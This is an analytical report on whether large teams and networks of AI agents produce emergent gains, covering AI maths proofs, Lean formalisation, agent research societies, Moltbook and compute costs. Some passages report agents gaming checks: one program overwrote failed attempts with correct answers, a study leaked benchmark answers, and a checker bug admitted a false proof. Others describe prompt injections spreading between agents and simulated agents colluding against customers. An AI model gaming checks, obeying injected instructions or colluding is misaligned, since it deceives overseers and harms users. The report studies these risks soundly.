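The agents also built on human mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had learned to produce singularities by combining an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions. The combined outside force in their constructions became irregular, which the prize problem does not allow, so the remaining step was to keep it smooth. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with several AI models, took that step for the Euler equations and announced their result the night before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said at a press briefing that the company's model had solved its Euler problem independently and by totally different means. However,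 OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, Scientific American reported. Buckmaster suspects that OpenAI benefited from the pair's unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before it was released, though the company cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

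### Would separate agents have found the proof?

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the written proof runs to 166 pages. One agent could write that much, so the hard part was finding the right construction, and many agents searching independently can find something that each would almost certainly miss. If each agent had a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding the construction, at least one of 10,000 agents would succeed 86% of the time without communicating. If the chance were 1 in a million, the same 10,000 agents would succeed only 1% of the time, and communication would look essential. Nobody has published the success rate of agents working alone, so the size of the group doesn't show whether communication was needed.

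The best evidence for interaction is that agents working on Navier–Stokes received the Euler solution, and the successful group received insights from other groups. This resembles the experiments by Park and colleagues, in which teams did well because each agent could start from the best progress so far. However, people arranged both transfers, so this is stronger evidence for sharing results than for the idea that large groups organise themselves.

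The new model probably mattered more. The proof came eight days after the model's training began, and fewer than 100 agents had been enough for the Euler problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira also note that OpenAI later announced the same model had resolved more than 100 further open problems across most areas of mathematics.

Smaller collaborations have had comparable success. In August 2026, a Claude model coordinating about sixty subagents proved that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where the hypothesis places them. The previous proven share was about 42%. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, found with Claude, on 20 November. The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. According to *AI-assisted proof of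 the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), Alpöge personally guided the Riemann search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together. Such results therefore do not require a very large group of agents, though using one may reduce the expert guidance needed.

Using many agents can also make a model try harder. The instructions OpenAI published for a July 2026 proof of another old conjecture told the model to delegate work to as many as 64 agents. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland said in Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of the instructions' text was there to make the model put in the necessary effort. A single agent given ordinary instructions might stop much sooner, which would make a team look better for reasons unrelated to communication.

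### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995. In 2026, two teams of Claude agents worked on formalising the proof, which means writing out every step in Lean, including those that mathematicians consider too obvious to mention. Mathematicians had expected this to take years.

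The first team, which Anthropic reported on in September, had dozens of agents and took 11 days in August. Earlier attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform built around a graph that links every statement to the smaller statements it depends on. An agent could split a hard statement into parts or use the graph to find unproved parts that were ready to work on. The platform stored statements separately from their proofs, so many agents could work in parallel without editing the same file. People guided the agents only with occasional remarks about priorities, such as that one object "sounds high priority".

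Excerpts from the agents' reasoning in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* show some of what they gained from one another. Before an agent worked on a statement, others usually checked that it was true. On the last day, a reviewing agent approved a false lemma, and another agent caught the mistake by computing a case that the reviewer had only argued about. On the tenth day, an agent handed over a step it had estimated would take weeks. The agent that took it on finished in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because a proof it had written earlier contained the difficult part.

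*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes the second run, in which 1,000 agents worked without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. Each agent had its own virtual machine with no internet access. The team began with 60 statements (the theorem and 59 intermediate milestones), the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route and 47 lemmas that the first team had proved.

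One agent, the lead, was told to divide and assign the work, and the other 999 were helpers told to expect tasks from it. They coordinated through a shared database, where they claimed tasks, left notes and recorded finished work. This kind of database processes simultaneous requests in a consistent order, which can prevent two agents from claiming the same task. Finished proofs went into a shared code repository, where an automatic grader checked them.

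| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Model | Similar to Claude Fable 5.1 | Early Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | Just under 2 million |
| Coordination | Prove2Me's graph | Lead agent and shared database |
| Human direction during the run | Occasional priorities | None, but 19 automatic reminders to the lead |

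The second team was about nine times as fast and used a third as many tokens, so it produced about three times as many tokens per hour. The larger team can account for the higher hourly output, but if "dozens" means 50, a team twenty times as large produced only three times as much text per hour. Many helpers probably spent much of their time waiting for tasks or for Lean to finish checking. There are plausible reasons other than team size why the second run used fewer tokens, including a better model, a ready-made list of milestones and the lemmas from the first run.

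The agents still had to interact to finish so quickly. They averaged about 2 million output tokens each, barely enough to type out the finished proof of nearly 2 million lines, let alone work it out. One agent writing 100 tokens a second would need more than seven months to produce the team's 2 billion tokens. The result therefore passes the strict test of an emergent effect if time is held fixed and the alternative is 1,000 agents each attempting the whole theorem.

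The comparison is less clear if the operator divides the work in advance. Agents can prove one milestone while assuming the others, because Lean can fit the parts together using only their exact statements. A sufficiently detailed plan from the operator could therefore replace some of the communication between agents. The failed early attempts show that organisation matters, since the agents made little progress until they had a reliable record of what remained to be done. But Prove2Me also made Lean's checks faster, so even the comparison with those attempts does not isolate the effect of coordination.

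### A society of 936 AI scientists

*A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint by Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, examined work that was more open-ended than formalising a known theorem. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The humans set up hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents produced 936 studies, mostly experiments on small language models, and shared them on a preprint server. With 35 operators, the society was closer to an open network than to a single team, although its members shared the same infrastructure.

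The agents were good at checking work when they could run code. In audits, they recomputed headline findings from saved output files and reproduced every claim they tested. In the last week, one laboratory founded an agent-run journal. Its agent editor read the code behind three submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent audited its own paper, found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

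Referees that read only the text were much less reliable. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 deliberately broken drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. A guest editor converted 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion, so about half would have been misleading grounds for rejection. Many agents also ran on the same families of models and shared their blind spots, which reduces a review panel's effective team size.

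The agents' studies contained few new ideas. The largest group concerned continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 of these studies with 166 human papers on the subject. They found a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting in 90% of the human papers and 20% of the agents' studies. A proposed fix beat the strongest existing method in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. These gaps are very large, although the comparison favours the humans because leading conferences, which select for novelty, had accepted all of their papers.

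In a second comparison, with 202 matched human preprints, the human work scored only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. This result deserves less weight because two language models judged the papers from the text alone, and the study found text-only judges unreliable. The agents scored clearly higher on rigour, but their overall advantage in this comparison came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results.

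There is little sign that interaction helped the society accumulate discoveries. The agents exchanged about 9,500 chat messages, or roughly ten each over twelve weeks. They also read and reviewed one another's papers, but their citation chains were no longer than chance would produce. In controlled trials, showing agents one another's scores made them concentrate on an early leader instead of exploring. Interaction most clearly helped agents correct errors, though running the code was usually the decisive step.

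*A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a society of 10,000 agent researchers whose principal investigators competed for computing power by submitting grant proposals. A human "mayor" allocated resources but assigned no tasks. One laboratory reported a way to train language models to the same quality with about 30% less computing power. The laboratories that tested the method do not yet agree about the result. If it holds up, it would be a better example of a large population of agents producing something new and useful than anything in continual learning, although it would still need a comparison with agents working separately.

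### Two thousand agents and a mouse brain

In October 2026, OpenAI, the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research described another large deployment in OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*. Scientists had disrupted 1,947 disease-linked genes in mice and measured the effects on gene activity across about 7.7 million brain cells. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026) reported that nearly 2,000 agents turned the results into leads for laboratory research in 32 minutes.

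EconoTimes' *AI Agents Analyze Mouse-Brain Data in 32 Minutes, but Leads Need Testing* (2026) gives the exact number of agents as 1,946. That almost matches the number of genes, which suggests that most agents handled one gene each. If so, the agents hardly needed to interact. One agent doing 1,946 such jobs in succession, at 32 minutes each, would take 43 days. Cutting that to half an hour is useful, but agents working separately would save the same amount of time.

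Experts assessed a sample of the reports without knowing their source, but the proposed explanations still need laboratory tests. An experiment on living cells or animals can take weeks or months, so the 32 minutes cover only the quickest part of the research. The study did not show a wider gain in scientific productivity.

Stanford researchers have used 37,000 agents in a "virtual biotech" that can analyse tens of thousands of clinical trials, according to Scientific Computing World's *Stanford deploys 37,000 AI agents to create a virtual biotech*. The number of agents can be a poor measure of a team, because it may mainly reflect how much material there is to read.

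### Why mathematics and code suit large teams

In a large mathematical project, agents must rely on work they have not read. If each of the 29,500 theorems in the first Fermat proof had a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an unnoticed mistake, about 30 would be wrong, and any one of those could invalidate everything built on it. Lean rejects a proof with a missing or invalid step, so a team can add agents without a proportional increase in unnoticed errors.

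Lean also reduces how much the agents have to tell one another. To use a theorem, an agent needs only its exact statement and the knowledge that Lean has accepted the proof. It doesn't need the proof itself, so the proof can be long and ugly. Buckmaster called the first AI-generated proof he received from Alpöge "the most horrendous I have ever read", but Lean could still verify their Euler result.

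Software has similar advantages. Programmers can divide a program into parts with agreed connections and test the parts automatically. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. The compiler can build the Linux kernel, a demanding test that needs no human judgement. But tests can miss faults, so a program that passes them is less certain to be correct than a theorem that Lean accepts.

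Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement as written, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Lean can also contain bugs. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that let a very short false proof of the theorem pass. Large teams increase this risk, because thousands of agents looking for anything the checker will accept are more likely to find a loophole. Anthropic had two independent external programs recheck the first Fermat proof, which makes it much less likely that such a bug affected the result.

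Most of science has no equivalent of Lean for choosing between competing answers. *Verifiable Agentic Science on Public Infrastructure* reports that 30 agents asked to plan a reanalysis of the same study of bacterial genes proposed 18 different workflows, and only one plan matched the published workflow. Several workflows may be reasonable, so adding agents produces more possible analyses without showing which to trust.

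Gusev and Bernal Neira had the same problem when they gave groups of coding agents broad topics in optimisation and physical science. Within weeks, the agents produced notes, draft papers and formal proofs that the two researchers estimated would take them months to review. The researchers had found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but a larger group of agents would only have added to the work waiting for review.

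### Separating the team from the model

The two Fermat runs show why team effects are hard to measure. An older model ran in a small team and a newer model ran in a large one. To separate the effect of the model from that of team size, Anthropic would also have to run the older model with 1,000 agents and the newer one with a few dozen, giving every team the same milestones, lemmas and coordination software. Another run could let agents reuse proofs that Lean had accepted but not exchange notes or assign tasks. If that team did almost as well, most of the benefit would come from sharing proofs rather than from communication between agents.

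OpenAI cannot repeat the Navier–Stokes run in the same way, because the solution is now public and newer models may have learned it. It could examine the agents' messages to find out whether the key ideas came from one agent or several. But even if the proof combines ideas from ten agents, one of them might have found it alone given more time, so knowing who contributed what cannot replace a comparison group.

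A better test would randomly assign open problems to either communicating groups or separate agents with the same resources. Researchers would have to fix the instructions in advance and avoid moving agents or passing on insights midway, because such decisions helped OpenAI's run and would make the comparison uninterpretable. They would also need many problems, because even with 20 assigned to each setup, a gap as large as ten solved against four would occur by chance about one time in ten if communication made no difference. A model that has resolved more than 100 open problems makes such a test possible in principle, but a single attempt on the scale of Navier–Stokes costs millions of dollars.

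## What has happened where agents interact without a common operator?

The largest open network of agents that outsiders can study is Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote in topic forums called "submolts", and people are only supposed to watch. Each agent's owner chooses its model, instructions and goals, and nobody assigns work to the group as a whole.

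Many of the early agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that the programmer Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025 under another name. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes it as a loop around a set of text files. One file wakes the agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. Others hold its personality and a compressed history of what it has done. Each time the agent wakes, the language model reads these files and can edit them. On Moltbook, the agent then browses the forum, decides whether to write something, and goes dormant again.

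*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within 72 hours, and that by 31 January they were posting nearly 43,000 times a day. Agents debated their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism, published manifestos against humanity and seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called it "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen. A cryptocurrency token launched alongside the site rose by more than 1,800% in a day.

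The posts that agents rated highest were more ordinary. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, the most upvoted post at the time described a routine coding task. In the runner-up, an agent complained in Chinese about forgetting things. It had registered a second account because it had forgotten its first.

### Who was writing the posts?

Within days, 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reported that a badly configured database let anyone post as any agent on the site. Moltbook claimed 1.5 million agents, but the security company Wiz found from the same database that they belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, an average of 88 agents each. Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook* reported that many of the most popular posts about Moltbook on X were fake. The site went offline for about 44 hours, and when it returned on 3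 February every agent needed a new login.

Li tried to use timing to distinguish the agents' own activity from their owners', using data on 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, while one prompted by hand will post irregularly. For each of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Li counted the 15.3% of accounts with a result below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

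These percentages are much less reliable than they look. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time. Its score is √(1 − 0.5), or about 0.71, so it counts as unclear even though no human has intervened. Interruptions distort the score even more. If nineteen of the gaps between an agent's posts last four hours and one lasts 44, the agent scores about 1.5 and looks human-influenced, so an analyst has to exclude the outage from the calculation.

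Li's main check on the method also has a problem, because Li gives two explanations that cannot both be right. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, which Li attributes to owners logging their agents back in by hand. Over the first three days, however, the autonomous share rose to 47.9%, which Li attributes to scheduled agents not needing a manual login.

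The findings about the viral stories are more convincing because they do not depend only on timing. Li traced six themes to the first account that posted about each, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Anti-human manifestos fell from 0.43% of posts before the outage to 0.06% after it. The agents' habit of writing about "my human" came partly from the site's instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with.

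Some agents probably did write for themselves. Lewis selected three whose sub-second timing and other machine signatures ruled out a person typing, and found them using ideas from human culture as engineering tools. One was the chain of transmission in Islamic scholarship, which records who passed on a saying and from whom. Agents adapted it as a way to vet downloadable skills and authenticate memories. Three hand-picked cases cannot show how common such ideas were or whether anyone benefited from them.

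### Many comments, few conversations

Later researchers had far more data and dealt with possible human involvement in different ways. Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026), in *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, gathered 13.5 million posts and comments by 181,585 agents up to 15 June, then kept only the 30,076 agents that posted regularly over a sustained period. Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues (2026), in *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity*, counted every account as an agent. They compared Moltbook's first six months with six months of Reddit in 2008, starting when Reddit first let users create their own forums.

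| | Moltbook, January–July 2026 | Reddit, January–July 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts that posted or commented | 183,565 | 121,999 |
| Posts | 3.25 million | 1.08 million |
| Comments | 17.7 million | 3.12 million |
| Accounts that ever commented | 25% | 41% |
| Comments per commenting account | 390 | 62 |
| Similarity of forums that share members | 0.43 (chance: 0.35) | 0.61 (chance: 0.34) |

The last row shows how similar the subjects are in forums that share commenters, with 1 meaning identical subjects. People who frequented one Reddit forum tended to frequent others on related subjects. This tendency was weak on Moltbook, where the content of the submolts also drifted further from their names over the months.

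Agents on Moltbook commented often but seldom conversed. In Li's data, 93.8% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. Part of that gap is an artefact. Four accounts, probably under one operator, wrote 32.4% of all comments, almost all of them on 5 February, and comments posted in such bulk would not be expected to draw replies. The fourteen days of data also left little time to reciprocate. But Di Ciocco and colleagues found the same pattern over six months. The arrangement that stood out was one agent commenting on two others, neither of which responded.

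*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that agents on Moltbook hardly adapted to those they interacted with, and that the population developed neither lasting influencers nor shared points of reference. The sample was roughly 290,000 posts and 1.8 million comments by nearly 39,000 authors, according to The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void*. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found more evidence of social influence. Their agents responded strongly to social rewards, converged on the norms of particular communities and enforced those norms elsewhere on the site.

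These findings conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can learn from upvotes what a forum likes without responding to any particular agent, and a forum can develop a distinctive style without changing how any agent writes. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), based on 3.1 million posts by 179,062 agents over 100 days, found that submolts came to sound different mainly because they attracted agents that already wrote in a certain way. Agents in laboratory naming games do settle on shared conventions, but they score points for matching their partners, and Moltbook offers no comparable reward.

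Lai and colleagues found that Moltbook agents became more repetitive with age. They measured how far apart in meaning an agent's posts were in a given week, on a scale where identical texts score 0 and unrelated Reddit posts about 0.89. The agents averaged 0.49 and Reddit users 0.79. The agents' score fell by about 0.013 a week over their first four weeks. Their distance from other agents shrank much more slowly, and fewer than half of the agents observed for at least four weeks moved closer to their peers.

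There was no comparison group of agents that only read their own notes, so it is unclear whether talking to other agents made them dull. An agent that rereads a summary of its past every time it wakes might narrow just as fast on its own. The decline therefore doesn't meet the strict test for an emergent effect.

The agents that stayed varied had help from people. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners, some with highly varied agents and some with more typical ones, and surveyed 53 owners whose agents were more distinctive than the median, 50 of whom had adjusted their agent in some way. One owner noticed that his agent, which wrote about affordable food, was "always responding to the same stuff", and widened its subject to include finance. An agent can thus post on a regular schedule and still get its best ideas from its owner, which no analysis of timing would detect. James Evans co-wrote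 both this study and the essay predicting that the next intelligence explosion will come from people and agents together. The result fits that view better than the idea that agents develop a culture on their own.

### How active is Moltbook now?

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, as Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026) reported. The site is still running, but its count of registered agents greatly overstates its size. At the end of April it listed about 2.9 million, of which about 205,000 had a verified human owner and only about 180,000 had ever written anything.

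The number of active agents has barely changed since. Successive studies counted 179,062 by 6 May, 181,585 by mid-June and 183,565 by the end of July. An October revision of *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) put the figure at about 185,000. The studies collected their data differently, but they show little sign of rapid growth. Most accounts last less than two weeks, and only hundreds have stayed for three months or more.

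The agents that remain are still active. Weekly comments levelled off after the initial burst, while posts kept declining up to July. The site's counter showed 3.3 million posts on 7 June, and De Marzo and colleagues counted just over 4 million. If their data run to October, the site gained about 6,000 posts a day after 7 June, a seventh of the rate on 31 January.

De Marzo and colleagues also found that activity on Moltbook follows many of the statistical patterns of human forums. For example, a few agents and posts get most of the attention, and interest in a post fades in a similar way. This is real collective behaviour, but it's weak evidence of anything like a society, because simple processes can produce the same patterns. If a site shows popular posts to more readers, some posts will become far more popular than the rest, whether or not the readers understand them.

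### Trade between agents with different owners

Moltbook is also a poor place to look for economic effects. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) compares it to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. The agents are mainly used elsewhere, as personal assistants or coding tools, and their forum activity is secondary. A better test is whether agents hire, pay or bargain with other people's agents.

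There is little public evidence that agents without a common operator interact on any scale. The best record is Hodge's analysis of x402 payments. Even its higher estimate of agent commerce is under $4,000 a day worldwide. Some of that is agents buying data or computing from ordinary software, which involves no second agent. A purchase at a fixed price also requires no negotiation.

The adoption figures for A2A and MCP are far larger, but they count backers and downloads rather than completed tasks. An organisation can back a protocol without ever sending a task through it, and a single automated build system can download the same kit every day. Huawei's phone assistant is a more convincing case because it is a working product in which one company's agent delegates to another's. Public data don't include a count of the tasks that agents with different owners have completed for one another,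 or of how many of those customers came back. Card networks and phone makers may hold such records, so a larger private trade could exist.

Experiments on bargaining provide limited evidence. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, cite simulated markets in which competing agents divided the market between them without being told to. This shows that agents for different companies can coordinate, although here they did so at their customers' expense. Many of these markets had only two agents and fixed rules of exchange.

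### Are open networks still too sparse to judge?

Somebody who expects large effects from agent networks can reasonably reply that Moltbook is the wrong test. Lee and colleagues argue that no valid AI agent society exists yet, and propose four properties that one would need. Each rules out something that might otherwise look like a society:

| Property | What it requires | What lacks it |
|---|---|---|
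| Individualised objectives | Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against others' | A coding team with a planner, a programmer and a reviewer |
| Rules and governance | A shared system limits what agents may do and settles disputes | Agents that deal with one another ad hoc across the internet |
| Autonomy | The agents make the decisions, though people may set the goals | Trading programs that carry out fixed strategies |
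| Scale and complexity | Many agents influence one another over a long period | Three agents haggling over a price, or a chatbot that serves billions separately |

Moltbook operates at a large scale, but Lee and colleagues consider its evidence on autonomy and individual objectives limited, because public posts do not show how far owners steer their agents or what goals the agents have. They treat the site as a useful place to observe agents rather than as a society that was tried and failed.

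The threshold theory supports the same conclusion. In Puelma Touzel's model, lasting roles need agents that keep a stable identity, can read one another's past behaviour and meet in situations where complementary actions are rewarded. On Moltbook, most accounts disappear within weeks. In Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts between two agents happened when one came across a new post with few upvotes, and it matters little which agent replies. Nobody has measured the loop gain there, but a population like this should fall well short of the threshold, so the theory would predict no division of labour. That absence is therefore not evidence against sudden change in a better-connected network.

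That is a fair defence of the theory, but if Moltbook is too loosely connected to refute the forecasts, it cannot support them either, and people were wrong to see the beginnings of a takeoff there. The defence also gets weaker with time. Moltbook has had ten months, a very large population and a rich owner, and x402 has had longer. If agents gained a great deal from dealing with strangers' agents, there would probably be at least a few thriving niches by now, with repeat customers and growing sales.

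Meta could settle part of the question with a simple experiment. It could hide other agents' replies from randomly chosen agents for a month, then compare their writing and their performance in their outside jobs with those of the remaining agents. If there were no difference, that would suggest the replies had no effect on either.

The four properties of a society are also a poor guide to when a network starts to matter, because a network can do a lot of damage without having all of them. Trading programs with fixed strategies do not count as autonomous, for example, but they contributed to the flash crash of 2010.

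### Why failures may spread before benefits

For two strangers' agents to do useful business, each has to find the other, trust it, agree on terms and check the result. An attack can skip nearly all of these steps. In a prompt injection, for example, the victim's agent only has to read text in which someone has hidden an instruction, hoping the agent will obey it as if it came from its owner.

Such text was common on Moltbook from the start. Li cites a Simula Research Laboratory analysis that found injected instructions in 2.6% of content. If they were spread evenly, an agent reading 50 items would encounter at least one 73% of the time (1 − 0.974⁵⁰). Agents don't obey every instruction they read, and better models resist more of them, but each attempt costs the attacker almost nothing. *When Agents Talk* (2026) found that people bypassed Moltbook's agent verification to run spam and injection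 campaigns.

An attack keeps spreading from agent to agent only if each compromised agent compromises more than one other on average. If a hijacked agent's post reaches 1,000 agents and 0.05% of them obey and repost it, the average is 0.5 and the attack dies out. If 0.2% obey, the average is 2, and the attack doubles with each round until it runs out of susceptible agents. The theory of roles has the same kind of threshold, but an attack can cross this one with only a wide audience and a low rate of obedience, without long memory, reputation or complementary skills. A forum that shows every new post to visiting agents provides that audience.

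Moltbook's known failures were simpler than this. The exposed database put every agent at risk at once, but the fault was in a shared service, not in how the agents interacted. The flood of comments on 5 February was ordinary spam. It shows how easily one operator can dominate a network of agents, but the problem was fixable, since the four accounts' share of comments fell from 32.1% to 0.5% after the platform intervened. Moltbook's shallow conversations make it useless for collaboration, but they would also slow an infection that spread through replies.

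Outside forums, the argument still rests mostly on scenarios. Darius and colleagues describe a smart electricity grid where trading agents might all react to the same signal and make prices swing, or learn to keep prices high without agreeing to. In another scenario, agents handling social welfare gradually begin to score citizens, although nobody designed a scoring system. Darius and colleagues don't estimate how likely these outcomes are, and older trading software can already herd by reacting to the same signal.

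The argument that failures will come first is therefore supported more by plausible mechanisms than by evidence. Such failures are most worrying in networks that nobody hosts. When Moltbook's security failed, its owner could take the whole site offline and make every agent log in again. Agents that interact directly over A2A have no single host that could do the same.

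## What would slow the spread from agent networks to the wider economy?

Useful work by AI agents takes longer to have an effect than a harmful instruction, which can spread from a hijacked agent as soon as another agent reads it. Suppose a team of agents designs a more efficient water pump. Somebody has to pay for the computing, check the design, build the pump, persuade a water company to alter its plant and satisfy a regulator. Agents can speed up some of these steps, but the economy gains nothing until the last one is complete.

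### What a large team costs

OpenAI's executives said the Navier–Stokes run cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all its mathematical problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price of $50 per million tokens. At that price, the 130 billion tokens used for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million. The true cost may be quite different, because the agents ran on an unreleased model and the calculation leaves out the text they read.

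Smaller teams of agents can also be expensive. Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, spent $1.3 million running about 100 coding agents for 30 days, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. If the agents ran around the clock, each cost about $18 an hour. Most American programmers earn more than that, but each agent cost $13,000 a month whether or not anybody used its code.

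These sums are small compared with the value of a famous proof or a new drug. In ordinary office work, a team of agents has to outperform a single agent by enough to pay for the extra tokens, and in the controlled experiments it often didn't.

### How many such teams could run at once?

The 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents produced 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. That is about 410,000 tokens per second, or roughly 41 per agent on average.

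Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many output tokens the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips could have produced at the end of 2025. These chips supplied roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes they all ran Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and it depends heavily on how much text the model processes per request. The table divides Epoch AI's figures by 410,000 and applies Epoch AI's estimate that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year.

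| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Output tokens per second, end of 2025 | Teams of 10,000 agents, end of 2025 | Teams of 10,000 agents, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 49,000 | 170,000 |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 15,000 | 50,000 |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 1,200 | 4,100 |

The bottom row is probably closest to a long research project, in which agents keep rereading notes, code and messages. Even that row overstates the number of teams that could run on a leading model. GPT-6 Astra's output tokens cost about twelve times as much as Kimi K2.6's. If they also need twelve times as much computing, the 4,100 teams shrink to about 330. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI charges about twice what its models cost to run, while Moonshot charges close to cost. If so, the difference in computing is only half the difference in price, and the estimate doubles to about 660 teams. Other kinds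 of chip would add capacity, but customers already use much of it.

A few hundred teams, or a few million agents, is therefore a reasonable guess for the end of 2026, though it could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. At list prices, running 300 of these teams all year would cost nearly $200 billion.

A shortage of computing hardware could slow the spread. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* compares the tokens that GPT-5 could produce in a day with the tokens that would match a day of human work. It estimated in late 2025 that OpenAI had the hardware for about 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% range from 400,000 to 300 million. Seven million is enough to work on hundreds of hard problems but far too few to do the world's office work, as the world's workforce is more than a hundred times larger. Epoch AI concluded that so few digital workers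 could not drive explosive growth, even if AI could fully replace people.

The chip shortage may not last. If capacity grows 3.4-fold a year, it will be 39 times as large after three years. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a paper by Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also cites an estimate that better algorithms make models three times as efficient each year. If that applies to running models as well as training them, these trends together could let the world run about 1,000 times as many agents of today's ability by the end of 2029. Demand would absorb some of this increase, since Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest it is growing tenfold a year. Still, chip supply looks like a shorter-lived obstacle than the human and physical ones.

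### Checking the output

Programmers adopted agents early, so software offers the best evidence of what happens to the extra output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

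| Stage of work | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Autocomplete raised releases by 10% and agents working alongside developers raised them by 20%, which accounts for almost all of the increase. Agents working alone seem to have produced more code without adding many releases, although developers had had the least time to learn to use them.

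Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to work that people still do, especially code review. Users may also be a bottleneck. In four large app marketplaces, developers launched more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The study could measure software quality only indirectly, and it did not cover programs that companies write for their own use.

A team of 100 agents would lengthen the review queue unless it also made reviewing faster. Agents can review one another's code, and better models may write code that needs less checking, so 30% is not a permanent limit. But few other kinds of work have tests as good as those for software, let alone a proof checker like Lean.

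### Why the slowest necessary task limits the total

A restaurant whose cooks become ten times faster can't serve ten times as many meals if it has the same number of tables. Economists call an input like the tables a "weak link". How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. At σ = 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

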